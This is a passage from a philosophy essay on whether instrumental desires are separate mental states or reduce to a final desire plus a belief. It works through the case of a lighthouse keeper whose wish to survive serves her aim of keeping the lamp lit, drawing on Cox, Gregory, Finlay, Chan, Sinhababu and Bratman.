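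The offspring model is also incomplete. Sinhababu says a desire and a belief come together because desire directs attention. Someone who wants water notices taps and glasses, and so thinks of what she believes about them. King compares this to saying that two magnets snap together whenever they get close enough, which may be true but doesn't explain why magnets snap together and eggs don't. King thinks Sinhababu's account also fails to explain why a desire and a belief should produce this particular new desire. A defender of the puzzle piece model has less to explain, because no new desire appears, but still has to say what it is for a desire and a belief to click together, which is difficult.

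### The argument from necessitation

One argument for the reductive view starts from the idea that a fully rational person could not have the underlying desire and belief without also having the instrumental desire. Cox calls this the argument from necessitation and says that many philosophers consider it the best argument for the view. His example is Jane, who wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise is a means to that.

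1. Necessarily, if Jane wants to keep her health, believes that exercising is a means to keeping it, and is fully rational, then she wants to exercise.
2. The best explanation of this necessary connection is that her wanting to exercise consists wholly in those three things: her wanting to keep her health, her having that belief, and her being fully rational.
3. So her wanting to exercise consists wholly in those three things.

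There is nothing special about Jane, so if the argument works for her, it works for everyone, including the keeper.

The second premise depends on comparing explanations of why one thing guarantees another. The second thing may consist in the first, which is the explanation in the premise. The first may instead consist partly in the second. For example, being a square guarantees having four sides because having four sides is part of being a square. Or both might involve some third thing. In Jane's case, no third thing comes to mind, and it would be odd if wanting health consisted partly in wanting to exercise. So the explanation in the second premise seems better than the other two.

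Cox objects that the argument depends on an ambiguity in "fully rational". The essentials of the objection come from Amy Kind, who raised it against a similar argument by Sydney Shoemaker about our beliefs about our own minds.

"Fully rational" might mean that Jane conforms to every principle of rationality. That makes the first premise very plausible, because one of those principles requires people to want the means to their ends. But the second premise then gets the dependence backwards. Given Jane's desire for health and her belief about exercise, wanting to exercise is part of what her being fully rational consists in, so being fully rational can't be part of what wanting to exercise consists in. Cox compares this to paying taxes. If the law requires you to pay by the end of the year, you have fully obeyed it only if you have paid, but this is because paying is part of obeying the law,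 not because obeying the law is part of paying.

"Fully rational" might instead mean that Jane has a disposition to conform to the principles and that nothing prevents it from taking effect. Shoemaker seems to have had something like this in mind when he compared being rational to the powder in a bomb being dry. This reading avoids the circle, because a person can have a disposition before it takes effect, but it makes the first premise false. Dry powder explodes when lit because of the laws of nature, and we can conceive without contradiction of a world where it merely smoulders. Similarly, a disposition to want the means could at most make it a law of nature that Jane will want to exercise, but the argument requires a connection that holds in every possible case.

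Adding to the first premise that the disposition does take effect wouldn't repair it, because the disposition's taking effect partly consists in Jane's coming to want to exercise. The explanation would again be circular. Cox suspects that Smith's phrase "in a suitable relation" hides the same problem. If Jane's desire and belief are suitably related whenever they are in a position to trigger the disposition, they don't guarantee that she wants to exercise. If they are suitably related only once the disposition has taken effect, the relation already includes her wanting to exercise, and Smith hasn't explained what that is.

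The argument's conclusion is also odd. If wanting to exercise as a means to something else consists partly in being fully rational, then nobody could have that desire, because nobody is fully rational. An account of instrumental desire should apply to people who reason imperfectly.

Cox's objection seems to me decisive against the argument. It shows that the reductive view doesn't follow from a requirement of rationality such as Gregory's, but not that the view is false. A coherent keeper who attends to what the lamp depends on will want to survive, whether her wish is a new state or just the desire and belief behind it working together.

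### The argument from cognitive dynamics

Cox thinks a better argument starts from how instrumental desires come and go. If Jane is rational, she will come to want to exercise when she comes to want health and to believe that exercise is a means to it. If she wants to exercise only for that reason, she will stop wanting to when she loses either the desire for health or the belief. Cox uses "rational" in its dispositional sense and claims only that rational people usually behave this way.

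To explain the pattern, Cox assumes a functionalist picture of the mind, on which a state counts as a desire to exercise if it plays the role of such a desire. This leaves two hypotheses. On the causal hypothesis, Jane's desire for health and her belief about exercise cause a third state, which plays that role. On the constitutive hypothesis, the original desire and belief together play the role themselves. Cox regards both hypotheses as empirical. With a sufficiently advanced science of the brain, we could find out which states play which roles, but at present we have only indirect evidence. He offers three considerations in favour of the constitutive hypothesis, each of which he treats as stronger than the last.

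The weakest argument for the constitutive hypothesis is that it is more economical. Suppose the keeper has one final desire, to keep the lamp lit, and believes that forty different things would help. The constitutive hypothesis requires only that desire and those forty beliefs. On the causal hypothesis, she may also have forty further desires, and her mind would have to update each one whenever the desire or belief that produced it changed.

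But repeating an inference takes resources too, just as storing its conclusion does. A ship's navigator writes down the course she has worked out, although she could work it out again from the charts. Similarly, a mind that stored "I want to survive" might not have to start again from the lamp each time the weather changed. Whether storing conclusions or repeating inferences takes fewer resources may differ from one mind to another, so Cox is right not to rely much on this consideration.

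A rational keeper who wants the lamp to burn, and believes that this depends on her staying alive, is already disposed to act as if she wanted to survive. A separate desire to survive would add nothing to what she is disposed to do.

The point also applies to feeling, on Sinhababu's account of desire. When something a person wants becomes more likely, he holds, she feels pleasure roughly in proportion to the strength of the desire multiplied by the increase in probability. Suppose the keeper wants the lamp to burn with a strength of 100. As before, it has a 0.9 chance of burning if she lives and none if she dies. She finds a case of tinned meat, which raises her chance of living from 0.6 to 0.8. The lamp's chance of burning rises from 0.54 to 0.72, so her desire for it to burn gives her 18 units of pleasure. If she also had a separate desire to survive, with the strength of 90 that her situation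 calls for, the increase of 0.2 in her chance of living would give her another 18. Someone who believes in the separate desire has to say either that she feels twice the pleasure her final desire alone would produce, or that the derived desire doesn't produce pleasure in the usual way.

His third option is to say that the derived desire passes on the force of the final desire without adding to it. A belt that carries power from an engine to a saw adds no power, but the saw would stop without it. Cox's argument assumes that the final desire and the belief move the agent directly, without a derived desire in between. This is plausible, but someone who thinks that a desire for an end always works by first producing a desire for the means won't accept it.

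Even if the underlying desire and belief can move an agent directly, they may not always be active. In his 2009 paper, Sinhababu requires both to be "occurrent", or active in the agent's mind at the time. In the later précis of his book, he gives the example of knowing that a certain bus goes to the station he wants to reach, but not being motivated to board it because he doesn't attend to this fact in time. So a separate instrumental desire would be redundant only while the underlying desire and belief are active. At other times, it might motivate the agent when they do not.

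Cox puts the most weight on how closely instrumental desires depend on the desire and belief behind them. Smith found it striking that an instrumental desire disappears as soon as the agent loses either one. Effects can outlast their causes, and Smith saw no reason why an instrumental desire should disappear with its cause if it were just one that another desire had caused "way back when".

Cox thinks this is too quick, because some effects depend on their causes from moment to moment. A light stays on only while its switch is on, although the two are separate things. An instrumental desire could likewise be a separate state, sustained by the desire and belief behind it. But Cox argues that anyone who holds this view has to add the continuing dependence as an extra hypothesis, whereas the constitutive hypothesis already implies it. If Jane's desire to exercise is made up of another desire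 and a belief, it can't exist without them, just as a knife can't exist without its blade.

He adds that if the dependence were causal, we should expect it to fail now and then, leaving a stray instrumental desire after its base has gone. Cox says that if such desires exist, nobody has observed them, and that the constitutive hypothesis correctly predicts that there are none.

The step from the observed pattern to this prediction is weak. Cox describes how instrumental desires come and go in *rational* people. Both hypotheses account for that, since rational people who had separate instrumental desires would drop the ones that no longer served a purpose. The hypotheses differ about people who are not fully rational. On the constitutive hypothesis, even they cannot have an instrumental desire without the desire and belief behind it, because there would be nothing for it to consist in. The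 argument therefore depends on how these people behave, which Cox's observation doesn't cover.

### A shopping list without its reasons

One of Gregory's arguments for the separate-state view is about memory. When he goes shopping for groceries, he may remember that he wants eggs, milk and honey without remembering what he wanted the milk for. The list is useful because he can recall what to buy without also recalling the purpose of each item. But if wanting milk is just having a further desire and a belief about how milk would serve it, then remembering that he wants milk ought to involve remembering that desire and belief.

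Gregory compares instrumental desires with beliefs. We can imagine a creature that believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, but never stores the belief that the match is off. Whenever it needs to know about the match, it infers the answer again from the other two beliefs. Humans don't seem to work this way. We store the conclusion, and can often remember it long after we have forgotten how we reached it. He thinks it would make just as much sense for us to store our conclusions about what we want.

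Gregory admits that the argument isn't decisive. Someone who holds the reductive view could say that wanting lasagne, and believing that it requires milk, includes a disposition to think of milk in a shop. Milk could then come to mind without lasagne, even though there is no separate desire for milk. Gregory thinks this is possible but somewhat ad hoc, since we wouldn't say anything so complicated about belief.

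Sinhababu already uses the way desire directs attention to explain why hungry people notice food and daydream about it, so for him, at least, this explanation isn't ad hoc. A desire for lasagne should therefore draw a cook's attention to milk, whether or not she thinks of the lasagne. This explains why she notices the milk but not why she puts it in her basket. On Sinhababu's account, she is motivated to take the milk only if her desire for lasagne and her belief about how milk would help are both active. If she is no longer thinking of the lasagne, that belief doesn't seem to be active, and a stored desire for milk would explain her action better. Sinhababu could reply that a belief can be active without being conscious, much as a desire can be in the background of a decision.

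There is another way to avoid the separate desire. The cook may have forgotten about the lasagne but still believe that milk would be useful for *something* she wants. Without that belief, it would be strange for her to keep filling her basket. If an assistant asked what the milk was for, she would probably say "I can't remember, but I know I need it". Together with a general desire to achieve her ends, this vague belief about means could be the base for her wish for milk. However, not everyone will grant that she has such a general desire. This account also implies that her wish for milk rested on her desire for lasagne at first and on something else once she forgot the recipe. It seems simpler to say that she stored the wish.

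Unlike the cook, the keeper has only one end, so she can hardly forget what her survival is for. But during a long gale she may think only "I must stay alive", plausibly drawing on a stored conclusion. The shopping list is good evidence that people can store such conclusions, though weaker evidence about the form in which they store them. The keeper would try to stay alive through the night whether she had stored the desire "I want to survive" or only the belief "the lamp needs me to survive".

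### CoffeeWorld

A person who recalls an instrumental desire, but not the desire and belief behind it, may still have both. Gregory's more ambitious argument uses a case in which the belief is gone. He wants pleasure and believes that a café called CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, so he comes to want to go there next week. Then a friend tells him that the coffee is awful. He believes her but doesn't think about what this means for his plans. He now says no when asked whether CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, but when asked on another occasion whether he wants to go there next week, he says yes. If the two questions came up together, he would probably notice the conflict and change his mind.

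On the reductive view this can't happen, because his wish to go was just his desire for pleasure together with his belief that the coffee was good, so it ended when he lost that belief. Gregory finds this implausible because updating our desires takes mental work. Smith himself allows that a person may fail to combine a desire and a belief. If people can fail to form an instrumental desire when they have the desire and belief behind it, it would be surprising if they never failed to give one up after losing the belief.

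One reply is that the wish to visit has become a final desire, as when a man takes up ballet only to impress someone and later comes to love it for its own sake. That man wouldn't stop dancing just because you reminded him that the person he hoped to impress had moved away. But Gregory points out that the coffee drinker would very likely lose interest in visiting if you reminded him that he wanted to go only for the coffee, and that he now thinks the coffee is terrible. If reminding someone that a desire no longer has a point is enough to end the desire, it was not a final one.

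Another reply is that what remains is an intention. Intentions typically resist reconsideration, which is part of why they are useful. A man who has decided to go to a café doesn't reopen the question every time he learns something new about coffee. David Chan goes further and argues that intentions can explain all the motivation that people invoke instrumental desires to explain. The first of Gregory's two answers is that intending to do something arguably requires some desire to do it, in which case an intention couldn't survive the loss of the belief unless a desire survived too. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the coffee drinker's intention requires only the desire for pleasure, which he still has.

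In his second answer, he changes the case so that CoffeeWorld is in a distant country he will never visit. He has heard about its extraordinary coffee and likes to imagine how lovely a visit would be. His friend then tells him that the café owes its reputation to the local tourism board. He believes her, but may still wish for a while that he could visit. He never intended to go, so the remaining wish can't be an intention.

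This deals with the reply about intention, but it makes the wish harder to detect. In the original case, we might see the coffee drinker looking up buses. In the new one, our only evidence may be that he still finds the daydream pleasant, and he might now enjoy it for its own sake. Gregory could apply the same test as before by asking whether the daydream stops being pleasant once someone mentions the coffee. If it does, the wish was probably instrumental.

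A defender of the reductive view has two further replies, which seem to me better than the ones about final desires and intentions. The first is that the old belief hasn't entirely gone. People can believe one thing when asked about a subject and rely on the opposite when doing something else. Someone who knows that the clocks went back last night may still be annoyed that a shop hasn't opened. Perhaps the coffee drinker believes that the coffee is awful when he thinks about the café, but still relies on its being good when he thinks about next week. His wish would then still rest on both a desire and a belief, though his beliefs would conflict. Gregory stipulates that the belief has gone, but the behaviour he describes is also compatible with the man still having the belief and not drawing on it when he thinks about the café.

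The other reply is that the coffee drinker no longer wants to go to CoffeeWorld, and says he does because he remembers wanting to. This reply would be awkward for Cox, because he argues in the same essay that our introspective beliefs about our own attitudes depend on those attitudes as closely as instrumental desires depend on their bases, and that nobody has observed a stray introspective belief either. If "I want to go to CoffeeWorld" were an introspective belief that remained after the desire had gone, it would be a stray introspective belief. Cox could say that the coffee drinker is relying on memory, not introspection, since Cox accepts that we sometimes learn about our own minds by inference. But merely remembering wanting to go shouldn't make anyone look up buses, or feel disappointed on hearing that the café will be closed next week.

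CoffeeWorld is an imagined case, so it doesn't meet Cox's challenge to show that anyone has *observed* a stray instrumental desire. Experiments on wants that outlast their purpose would be better evidence. But the case does make stray desires look ordinary. Most people have set off upstairs to fetch something and realised halfway that they no longer need it. We can describe this without a stray desire, by saying that an old belief lingered or a habit took over, but someone who holds the reductive view has to find such a description every time. Someone who holds the separate-state view doesn't have to, because a mind that stores its conclusions will sometimes keep one for too long.

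I think this makes the separate-state view the more plausible account of at least some instrumental desires, though not necessarily all. If the question is empirical, as Cox says, the answer may differ from one desire to another. A keeper who reaches for a tin opener to open a tin probably doesn't need to store a desire for the tin opener. Her wish to survive is more likely to be a separate state, because she uses it every day for months, in dangerous situations that otherwise have little in common.

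### When the relief crew arrives

Suppose an unexpected calm in February lets a boat land a relief crew. The crew has plenty of food, can tend the lamp as well as the keeper can, and will stay until spring. The keeper is now in the same position as one with an equally good assistant, so if she is coherent, she should have no derived desire to survive.

Both views allow that her wish may persist after the boat lands. She might watch the crew carry their stores up the steps before it occurs to her that the lamp no longer depends on her. Until then she still believes "it will burn only if I live", so the desire and belief behind her wish are both still in place. People can be slow to revise their beliefs, and the reductive view allows for that.

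The views differ about what happens once she has given up that belief. On the reductive view, the wish goes with it, and she has nothing further to revise. On the separate-state view, losing the belief will usually cause her to lose the wish, but this is a second change and may not happen. It may also happen instantly, as a light goes out when it is switched off, so the wish vanishing at once would not refute the separate-state view.

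Suppose she no longer believes that the lamp would go out if she died. After supper, one of the crew sees her hide a tin of meat under her bunk. He asks whether the lamp would go out if she died, and she says no, the crew would look after it. Later he asks whether she wants to live until spring, and she says that of course she does. A separate-state theorist can accept both answers and say that her instrumental desire has outlasted the belief behind it. Someone who holds the reductive view needs another explanation. Hiding food may have become a habit. She may have started to love life for its own sake during the winter. Or she may not quite trust the crew with the lamp, despite what she says.

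The crew could partly work out which explanation is right. If she hid the tin merely out of habit, news that the meat was bad wouldn't lead her to put aside other food. If she has come to love life, she will still want to live when someone points out that she is no longer needed to tend the lamp. If she doesn't trust the crew, she will probably keep getting up at night to check the wick. But suppose she leaves the lamp to them and sleeps soundly. She replaces the bad meat with biscuits, but when someone asks what she is saving them for, she thinks for a moment and puts them back in the store. A stray desire to survive would explain all of this more simply than the alternatives.

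A wish can also outlast part of its justification. If the crew are novices, the lamp might have a 0.6 chance of burning until spring without her, compared with 0.9 if she lives. Before they came, it had no chance without her, so the right strength for her wish to survive was 90, and now it is 30. On the reductive view, the strength of her wish depends directly on how much she wants the lamp to burn and how likely she thinks it is to burn with and without her, so it falls as soon as her confidence in the novices rises. On the separate-state view, she may have stored the wish at its old strength, and it will stay at 90 until something prompts her to reconsider. If she sincerely puts the novices' chances at 0.6 but still guards herself as carefully as when the lamp had no other keeper, her wish to survive may be out of date.

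## Whether the final desire or an intention does the work instead

Even if the keeper has a separate desire to survive, something else may move her to bar the door. Philosophers have proposed that it could be her capacity to respond to reasons, her desire for the lamp to burn, or an intention or plan. If any of these is enough, she could protect herself without the desire to survive.

### The coin in the slot

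Nagel asked how thirst, even combined with knowing how vending machines work, can get someone to put a coin in a slot. As Finlay explains, Nagel and Korsgaard don't think it is enough to reply that human minds happen to work that way, because this leaves out the most important feature of the connection, its rationality.

Nagel considered cases where a desire and a belief motivate someone in a way that isn't rational. Suppose a keeper wants the lamp lit, believes that pouring the oil into the sea would put it out, and for that reason feels moved to pour the oil away. Even if we found the mechanism in her brain that produces this response, her behaviour would still make no sense. So a mechanism can't be what makes sense of the ordinary keeper, who saves the oil. Nagel thought that anyone who explains both keepers by how their minds happen to work still has to say why only one keeper's behaviour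 makes sense.

Korsgaard imagined a being who was capable of means-end reasoning "but who was not motivated by it", in a passage that Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* quotes in full. A keeper numb with cold might be like this for an hour. She hears the door banging, knows what will happen to her and the lamp if she leaves it, and still wants the lamp lit, but she stays in her chair. Korsgaard thinks Hume would have to say that the keeper doesn't really want the lamp lit, or that she wants something else more. Korsgaard prefers to call the keeper "truly" irrational, because she recognises a reason and fails to respond to it. Rage, grief and illness can all have this effect, so a reason need only be capable of moving us in so far as we are rational.

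Rationalists conclude that a rational keeper who bars the door is moved by her recognition that she ought to. Her desire for the lamp may give her a reason to bar the door, but neither that desire nor a desire to survive motivates her to do it. Rationalists can therefore accept step 5 of the original argument, that she will protect herself, without relying on step 4, that she desires to survive.

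Russell objects that Korsgaard explains why reason sometimes fails to move people but not how it ever succeeds. In his comparison, when something flammable fails to catch fire, we can look for a cause, such as damp. But we can also ask how flames make anything burn, and saying that the thing was flammable doesn't answer that. Korsgaard points out that nobody demands a special mechanism to explain how a good argument convinces a rational person. Russell replies that barring a door requires bodily movement, whereas being convinced doesn't. He is mainly attacking the idea that reason can move people who have no relevant desire at all, but his question is just as hard to answer on the rationalist account of the keeper.

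### Motivation towards making it so

Finlay agrees with the rationalists that people can act on reasons, and that it isn't just a lucky accident that we pursue the means to our ends. He argues that we can explain this by looking more closely at what it is to desire something:

1. To desire an end is, at least in part, to have motivation towards it.
2. Motivation is always towards some kind of activity, but many ends are not things that anyone can do.
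3. So motivation towards an end must be motivation towards *making it so*.
4. To believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that it is part of making the end so, or that it helps to.
5. So anyone who desires an end already has motivation towards what she believes are the means.

Finlay thinks his opponents accept the first premise, since Nagel asked how thirst could motivate someone to insert the coin, not how it could motivate them to drink. To support the next two, Finlay considers a parent who wants his children to be happy. Their being happy isn't something the parent can do. He also doesn't simply want to *make* them happy, because he would be just as satisfied if they managed it themselves. If a desire could motivate a person only to do the very thing desired, this parent would have no motivation and so, by the first premise, no desire, which is absurd.

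The keeper's desire is of the same kind. The lamp's burning is not an action she can perform, so no action is related to her goal as drinking is to thirst. Trimming the wick is only a way of keeping the lamp burning, and barring the door is a less direct one. If it is puzzling that her goal can lead her to bar the door, it should be just as puzzling that it can lead her to trim the wick.

Finlay's account also covers the keeper who pours the oil away. She may be acting on some strange impulse, but it can't be a desire for the lamp to burn, because that desire is motivation to make it burn. The ordinary connection between desiring an end and being motivated to bring it about is special because it is part of what desiring is, so no further norm is needed to pick it out.

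Inserting a coin still *looks* remote from thirst, and Finlay explains this with Donald Davidson's idea that people act under descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch, lights up a room and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He has done one thing, which we can describe in three ways, but he meant to turn on the light. Similarly, someone putting coins in a vending machine will probably say, if asked, that she is getting a drink. "Pushing small metal disks through a slot" is just as true, but it hides her motive.

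Similarly, when the keeper bars the door, she is both saving her life and keeping the lamp lit, and on Finlay's account she does it under the description "keeping the lamp lit". That fits most nights well, but it fits less well in the middle of a long gale, when she might say "staying alive" if asked what she was doing. But people often describe what they are doing by its nearest purpose. A man looking for change to buy a drink may say that he is looking for coins, and mention the drink only if asked what they are for. If the keeper would go on to mention the lamp, Finlay can still say that her desire for the lamp moves her, and that her belief about what the lamp needs directs that desire.

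However, if desiring something is being motivated to make it so, as Finlay's account has it, the keeper seems to desire survival after all, since she is motivated to make it so that she survives. Finlay avoids this by holding that, strictly speaking, desiring involves motivation towards something *for its own sake*. This makes step 4 false, but only by ruling out all instrumental desires, including the desire of Hume's man to exercise. Someone who uses the word less strictly could accept Finlay's whole explanation and still say that the keeper wants to survive. His argument shows that she doesn't need a second source of motivation, but leaves open whether the motivation to survive that comes from the first source counts as a desire.

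### Whether anyone could want the end and ignore the means

If desiring is just being motivated, explaining an action by a desire may seem empty. Finlay answers that desiring is a mental activity that can cause outward action but can also occur without it. In his example, Jason desires his brother's wife but never acts on the desire or lets anyone find out. Yet when he considers a job abroad, he may find himself counting the distance from her as a drawback, though he rejects the thought at once. Desiring an end can consist in protecting it in this way, looking for means to it, or planning how to reach it.

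Finlay adds that this activity is progressive. If you don't know how to get what you want, looking for a way counts as seeking it, but once you have found a satisfactory way, you are still seeking it only if you take some further step. So Korsgaard's being is impossible, at least if she has no competing motive. If she sees how to achieve her end and makes no move towards it, even in thought, she isn't desiring it at that moment.

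Finlay can allow that the keeper numb with cold still has a standing disposition to want the lamp lit, or that her mind keeps returning to the door although her legs don't move. This is plausible for someone half frozen, and less plausible for a keeper who is warm and alert, says she wants the lamp lit and that it will go out unless she bars the door, and then keeps sitting there with nothing else on her mind. But it is also hard to believe that this keeper means what she says.

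Korsgaard would object that Finlay has ruled out a kind of irrationality by definition. He accepts something close to this, arguing in *Against All Reason?* that there is no general norm of reason telling us to take the means to our ends. People would have to be able to violate such a norm, and we would have to be able to reasonably expect them to meet it. He finds no version that satisfies both conditions.

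Finlay admits that his explanation fails if motivation isn't essential to desire. Strawson's Weather Watchers, who care about sunshine but can't act, are a problem for him, though he could say that they still look for ways to bring it about. The keeper's case avoids this problem because the original argument predicts what she will do, and so already assumes that her desire for the lamp can move her. Given that assumption, Finlay's explanation of why she bars the door has an advantage over the rationalists', because it doesn't need a separate faculty whose power to move her is as puzzling as what it was supposed to explain.

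### Deciding on the means

David Chan agrees that desires for means are redundant, but he thinks that intention explains the motivation better. On his definition, a desire represents its object as desirable in some way. The keeper sees something desirable in a lighted lamp. She has also decided to put an iron bar across a door, though she need not see anything desirable in having it there. Chan argues that a desire for the means would have no motivational role of its own and is not needed for any other role. He thinks that what people call an instrumental desire is better understood as an intention, which is a different kind of mental state.

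An intention can settle a choice that desires leave open. Suppose the keeper can sit out a gale in the kitchen or in the lamp room, and the lamp's chances are the same either way. Her desire for the lamp to burn doesn't favour either room, and neither would a derived desire to survive, but she still has to go to one of them.

This is one reason why Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, treats intentions as states of mind that we can't reduce to desires and beliefs. He argues that people are planning creatures who decide in advance what to do, sometimes between options they find equally attractive, and that these decisions help them coordinate their actions over time and with other people.

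Suppose the keeper expects two dry days in December, long enough to mend the storeroom roof or reseal the panes round the lamp. Both jobs would help the lamp. She can sensibly want to do both even if she knows she has time for only one, just as Bratman can want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper. But she can't rationally *intend* to do both. Bratman holds that a person's intentions should fit together into one plan that she could carry out in full if her beliefs were true.

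If she decides to fix the roof, her intention means she has to work out how, such as where to find tar. It rules out using the same two days for the panes. When the dry weather comes, it guides what she does, and she moves her ladder until she reaches the leak. It also keeps her from reopening the question unless she has learned something new. Her plan can be sketchy at first. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a planner has to fill in such a plan with workable smaller plans when the time comes, and needs a special reason to give it up.

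Bratman defends these demands largely on practical grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists among the benefits of planning that we can decide in advance for situations where we won't be able to deliberate well. A keeper who has already decided where to shelter needn't work it out in the dark. But a useful habit of sticking to plans can lead to pointless actions. The keeper who goes on hiding tins after the relief crew arrives may be carrying out a plan she made in January and hasn't reconsidered. Even if it was sensible for her to form the habit, that doesn't make it sensible to hide another tin.

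### Intended and merely expected

We don't intend everything we expect to result from our actions. Bratman imagines that he intends to run a marathon and believes that running it will wear down his sneakers. He also intends to get to the track by nine, as a means to running the race, so he will think about how to get there on time and adjust his route if a road is closed. But he doesn't intend to wear down his sneakers, so he won't look for ways to do it or check during the race that it is happening.

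A person can foresee an outcome without intending it. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Bratman's case of two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber plans to win the war by killing the children in an enemy school. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory next to the school, and knows that this will kill the children. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths as a means. So we can't conclude that the keeper intends to survive just because she foresees that her actions will keep her alive.

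It also isn't enough that she keeps herself alive intentionally. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. Both shots are difficult, and he knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He hits the first by skill, as he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. If that means he intended to hit it, then he must also have intended to hit the other, since he tried equally hard at both. But it would be irrational to have two intentions he knew he couldn't carry out together, whereas trying for both targets was reasonable. Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. Perhaps he intended only to *try* to hit each target.

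Some philosophers say instead that he did intend to hit both targets, and that a good reason to try for both can override the demand for consistency. Even on their view, the sneakers example shows that an agent can expect an effect of an action without intending it. The keeper's survival could be such an effect.

### The place of survival in the keeper's plan

The keeper plans to keep the lamp burning until spring. Her survival could be a step in her plan, like getting to the track by nine, or an expected by-product, like the worn sneakers. It could also be a presupposition, something she takes for granted when she makes the plan.

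Suppose that in November she writes a schedule for cleaning the lens on the first day of each month through March. She assumes that she will be alive in March to climb the stairs, just as she assumes that the stairs will still be there, and she doesn't ask how to make sure of either. Her survival is then a presupposition of her plan, something she believes rather than intends. This belief still affects her planning, because if she came to think that she would die in February, the entry for March would no longer fit her beliefs and she would have to change it.

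She knows that she can't clean the lens in March unless she is alive, but Bratman's example of a basketball player suggests that she doesn't have to intend to be alive. The player intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that shooting it involves stopping on his left foot. Because he is skilled, he can rationally plan just to shoot, without also planning to stop on his left foot. Being alive until spring is likewise part of tending a lamp until spring, and a healthy keeper can leave it out of her plan, as Broome's Queen can leave out being awake at six.

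Survival is a by-product if it results from something she does for another reason. Suppose she keeps a stove burning in the oil store, where she also sleeps, because the oil thickens in the cold. She knows the stove also keeps her from freezing, but she lit it only for the oil. She doesn't look for ways to get this benefit or check that she is getting it. But the rest of her plan depends on her survival, while the runner's plan doesn't depend on his sneakers wearing out. Her survival is therefore both a by-product of heating the oil and a presupposition of cleaning the lens in March. If an equally good assistant were there to clean the lens and do everything else, her survival could be only a by-product.

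One morning she wakes with a headache and discovers that the stove is leaking fumes. She can no longer take it for granted that she will wake up tomorrow, so staying alive becomes a problem for her to solve. She considers sleeping on the stairs. She gives up her plan to block the draught under the door, because that would trap the fumes, and wakes herself twice in the night to check that her head is clear. Survival is now a step in her reasoning, as getting to the track by nine is in the runner's. Once she has mended the stove, she can take her survival for granted again.

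Survival can also become a step in a plan when nothing threatens it. Suppose it is September, and the lighthouse keeper must order all her food from the last supply boat before winter. She can work out how much oil to order from what the lamp burns in a night, but to work out how many tins she needs, she has to start from the aim of living until spring and reason back to what one person eats. If the boatman tells her that people who live on tins get scurvy, she adds lemons. "Keep the lamp burning until spring" was only the outline of a plan, and providing for herself is one of the details she has to fill in. Once the larder is full, she can write her November cleaning schedule without thinking about food.

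A nervous keeper might make plans for her own survival every day, even when she is safe and has plenty to eat. Bratman's theory allows this, but her goal doesn't require it, and it would take time and attention that she could give to the lamp. A keeper who plans no more than her goal requires will intend to survive only when she has a threat to deal with or some provision to make.

### Intending and wanting

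On the night of the fumes, the keeper intends to stay alive. If people always want what they intend, she also wants to stay alive, and Chan hasn't eliminated the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus among philosophers of intention that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, in the sense in which trying to get something is a sign of wanting it. On this view, a person who reluctantly does her duty wants to do it, even if she says she doesn't, and lacks only an appetite for it.

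Chan can reply that he uses "desire" more narrowly, for states that represent their object as desirable. Even in the broad sense, the consensus doesn't establish that the keeper has a desire to stay alive separate from her intention to. Wanting to stay alive might just be one aspect of intending to. So on nights when survival is a step in her plan, step 4 may be true, but only because "desire" covers intentions as well.

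Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, reverses Chan's proposal and argues that human intentions are made of desires. On his account, someone intends a result if she desires it, believes a certain situation will arise in which acting a certain way would make the result more likely, and would start acting that way, without further reasoning, if she believed the situation had arisen. He takes the intention to be the desire itself when it is accompanied by this belief and this disposition to act.

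He then tries to explain what Bratman says intentions do. Because desires direct attention, someone who intends to go to the library starts thinking about buses. We seldom reconsider our intentions because we seldom reconsider *any* of our mental states unless something prompts us. And our beliefs about what we are going to do keep us from making conflicting plans. If the keeper believes she will spend the dry days on the roof, she won't plan to spend them on the panes, because she doesn't plan things she believes she won't be in a position to do.

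Sinhababu also argues that intentions are sometimes unstable in the same way as desires. In one example, Susie intends to break up with Robert tonight, and knows exactly how he will plead and how charming he will look. When she sees him, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Sinhababu argues that this happens because vivid images strengthen desires. A keeper who intends to stay off the gallery might similarly change her mind when she sees the lamp flicker, even if she had foreseen it.

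Sinhababu's account is less convincing when the options are equally attractive. Her desire for the lamp supports mending the roof as much as resealing the panes. If her intention to mend the roof is only that desire with a suitable belief, it is unclear why she should stick to the roof all morning. Sinhababu can say that she now believes she will mend it, and that this belief keeps her from planning anything else. But he allows that when two desires are about equally strong, small fluctuations can change a person's intention, and with it her belief about what she will do, several times between leaving a table and reaching the bar. People may choose drinks that way, but someone who changed her mind that often while mending a roof would waste much of the dry weather switching between tasks. Bratman explains more simply why people usually stick to one task.

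If Sinhababu is right, though, the keeper does desire to survive after all. In this paper he says that an agent desires and intends each event in the chain from her action to her goal. When the keeper is ready to bar the door for the sake of the lamp, her survival is one of those events, so she both desires and intends it. He adds that we shouldn't count the force of such a desire separately, and suggests that it is just the force of the final desire behind it. So her desire to survive gives her no extra motivation to bar the door. By the time of *Humean Nature*, he no longer counted such combinations as desires.

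### Wanting what one could not intend

Intentions can't replace instrumental desires in every case, because people can want something as a means even if they could never plan to bring it about. One example is the wish to visit CoffeeWorld in the distant-country version of that case. Another is Sarah's wish that the people taking her to the dentist would leave her alone, since she doesn't control what they do.

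Suppose the keeper has filled the lamp for the night and then catches a fever that leaves her too weak to get up. Whether she lives now depends on whether the fever breaks, and she believes that nothing she does will make any difference. She has no means to consider, no competing plans to rule out and no action to guide, so an intention to survive would have no function. Yet she may still hope, for the sake of the lamp, that she will live, and it would be strange if she cared about the lamp but had no such hope.

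Finlay can explain this hope more easily than Chan can. He holds that desiring something can consist in looking for a way to help it along, even when we believe it is out of our control. The keeper's desire for the lamp could lead her to listen to her own breathing and go over what is within reach, although she expects to find nothing. Chan has to explain her hope without an intention, because the keeper has none. He could say that her hope is just her desire for the lamp together with her belief that the lamp depends on her. But that is the reductive view, and if it explains her hope tonight, it could also explain her wish to survive on nights when she has a plan.

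## Whether the answer changes any prediction

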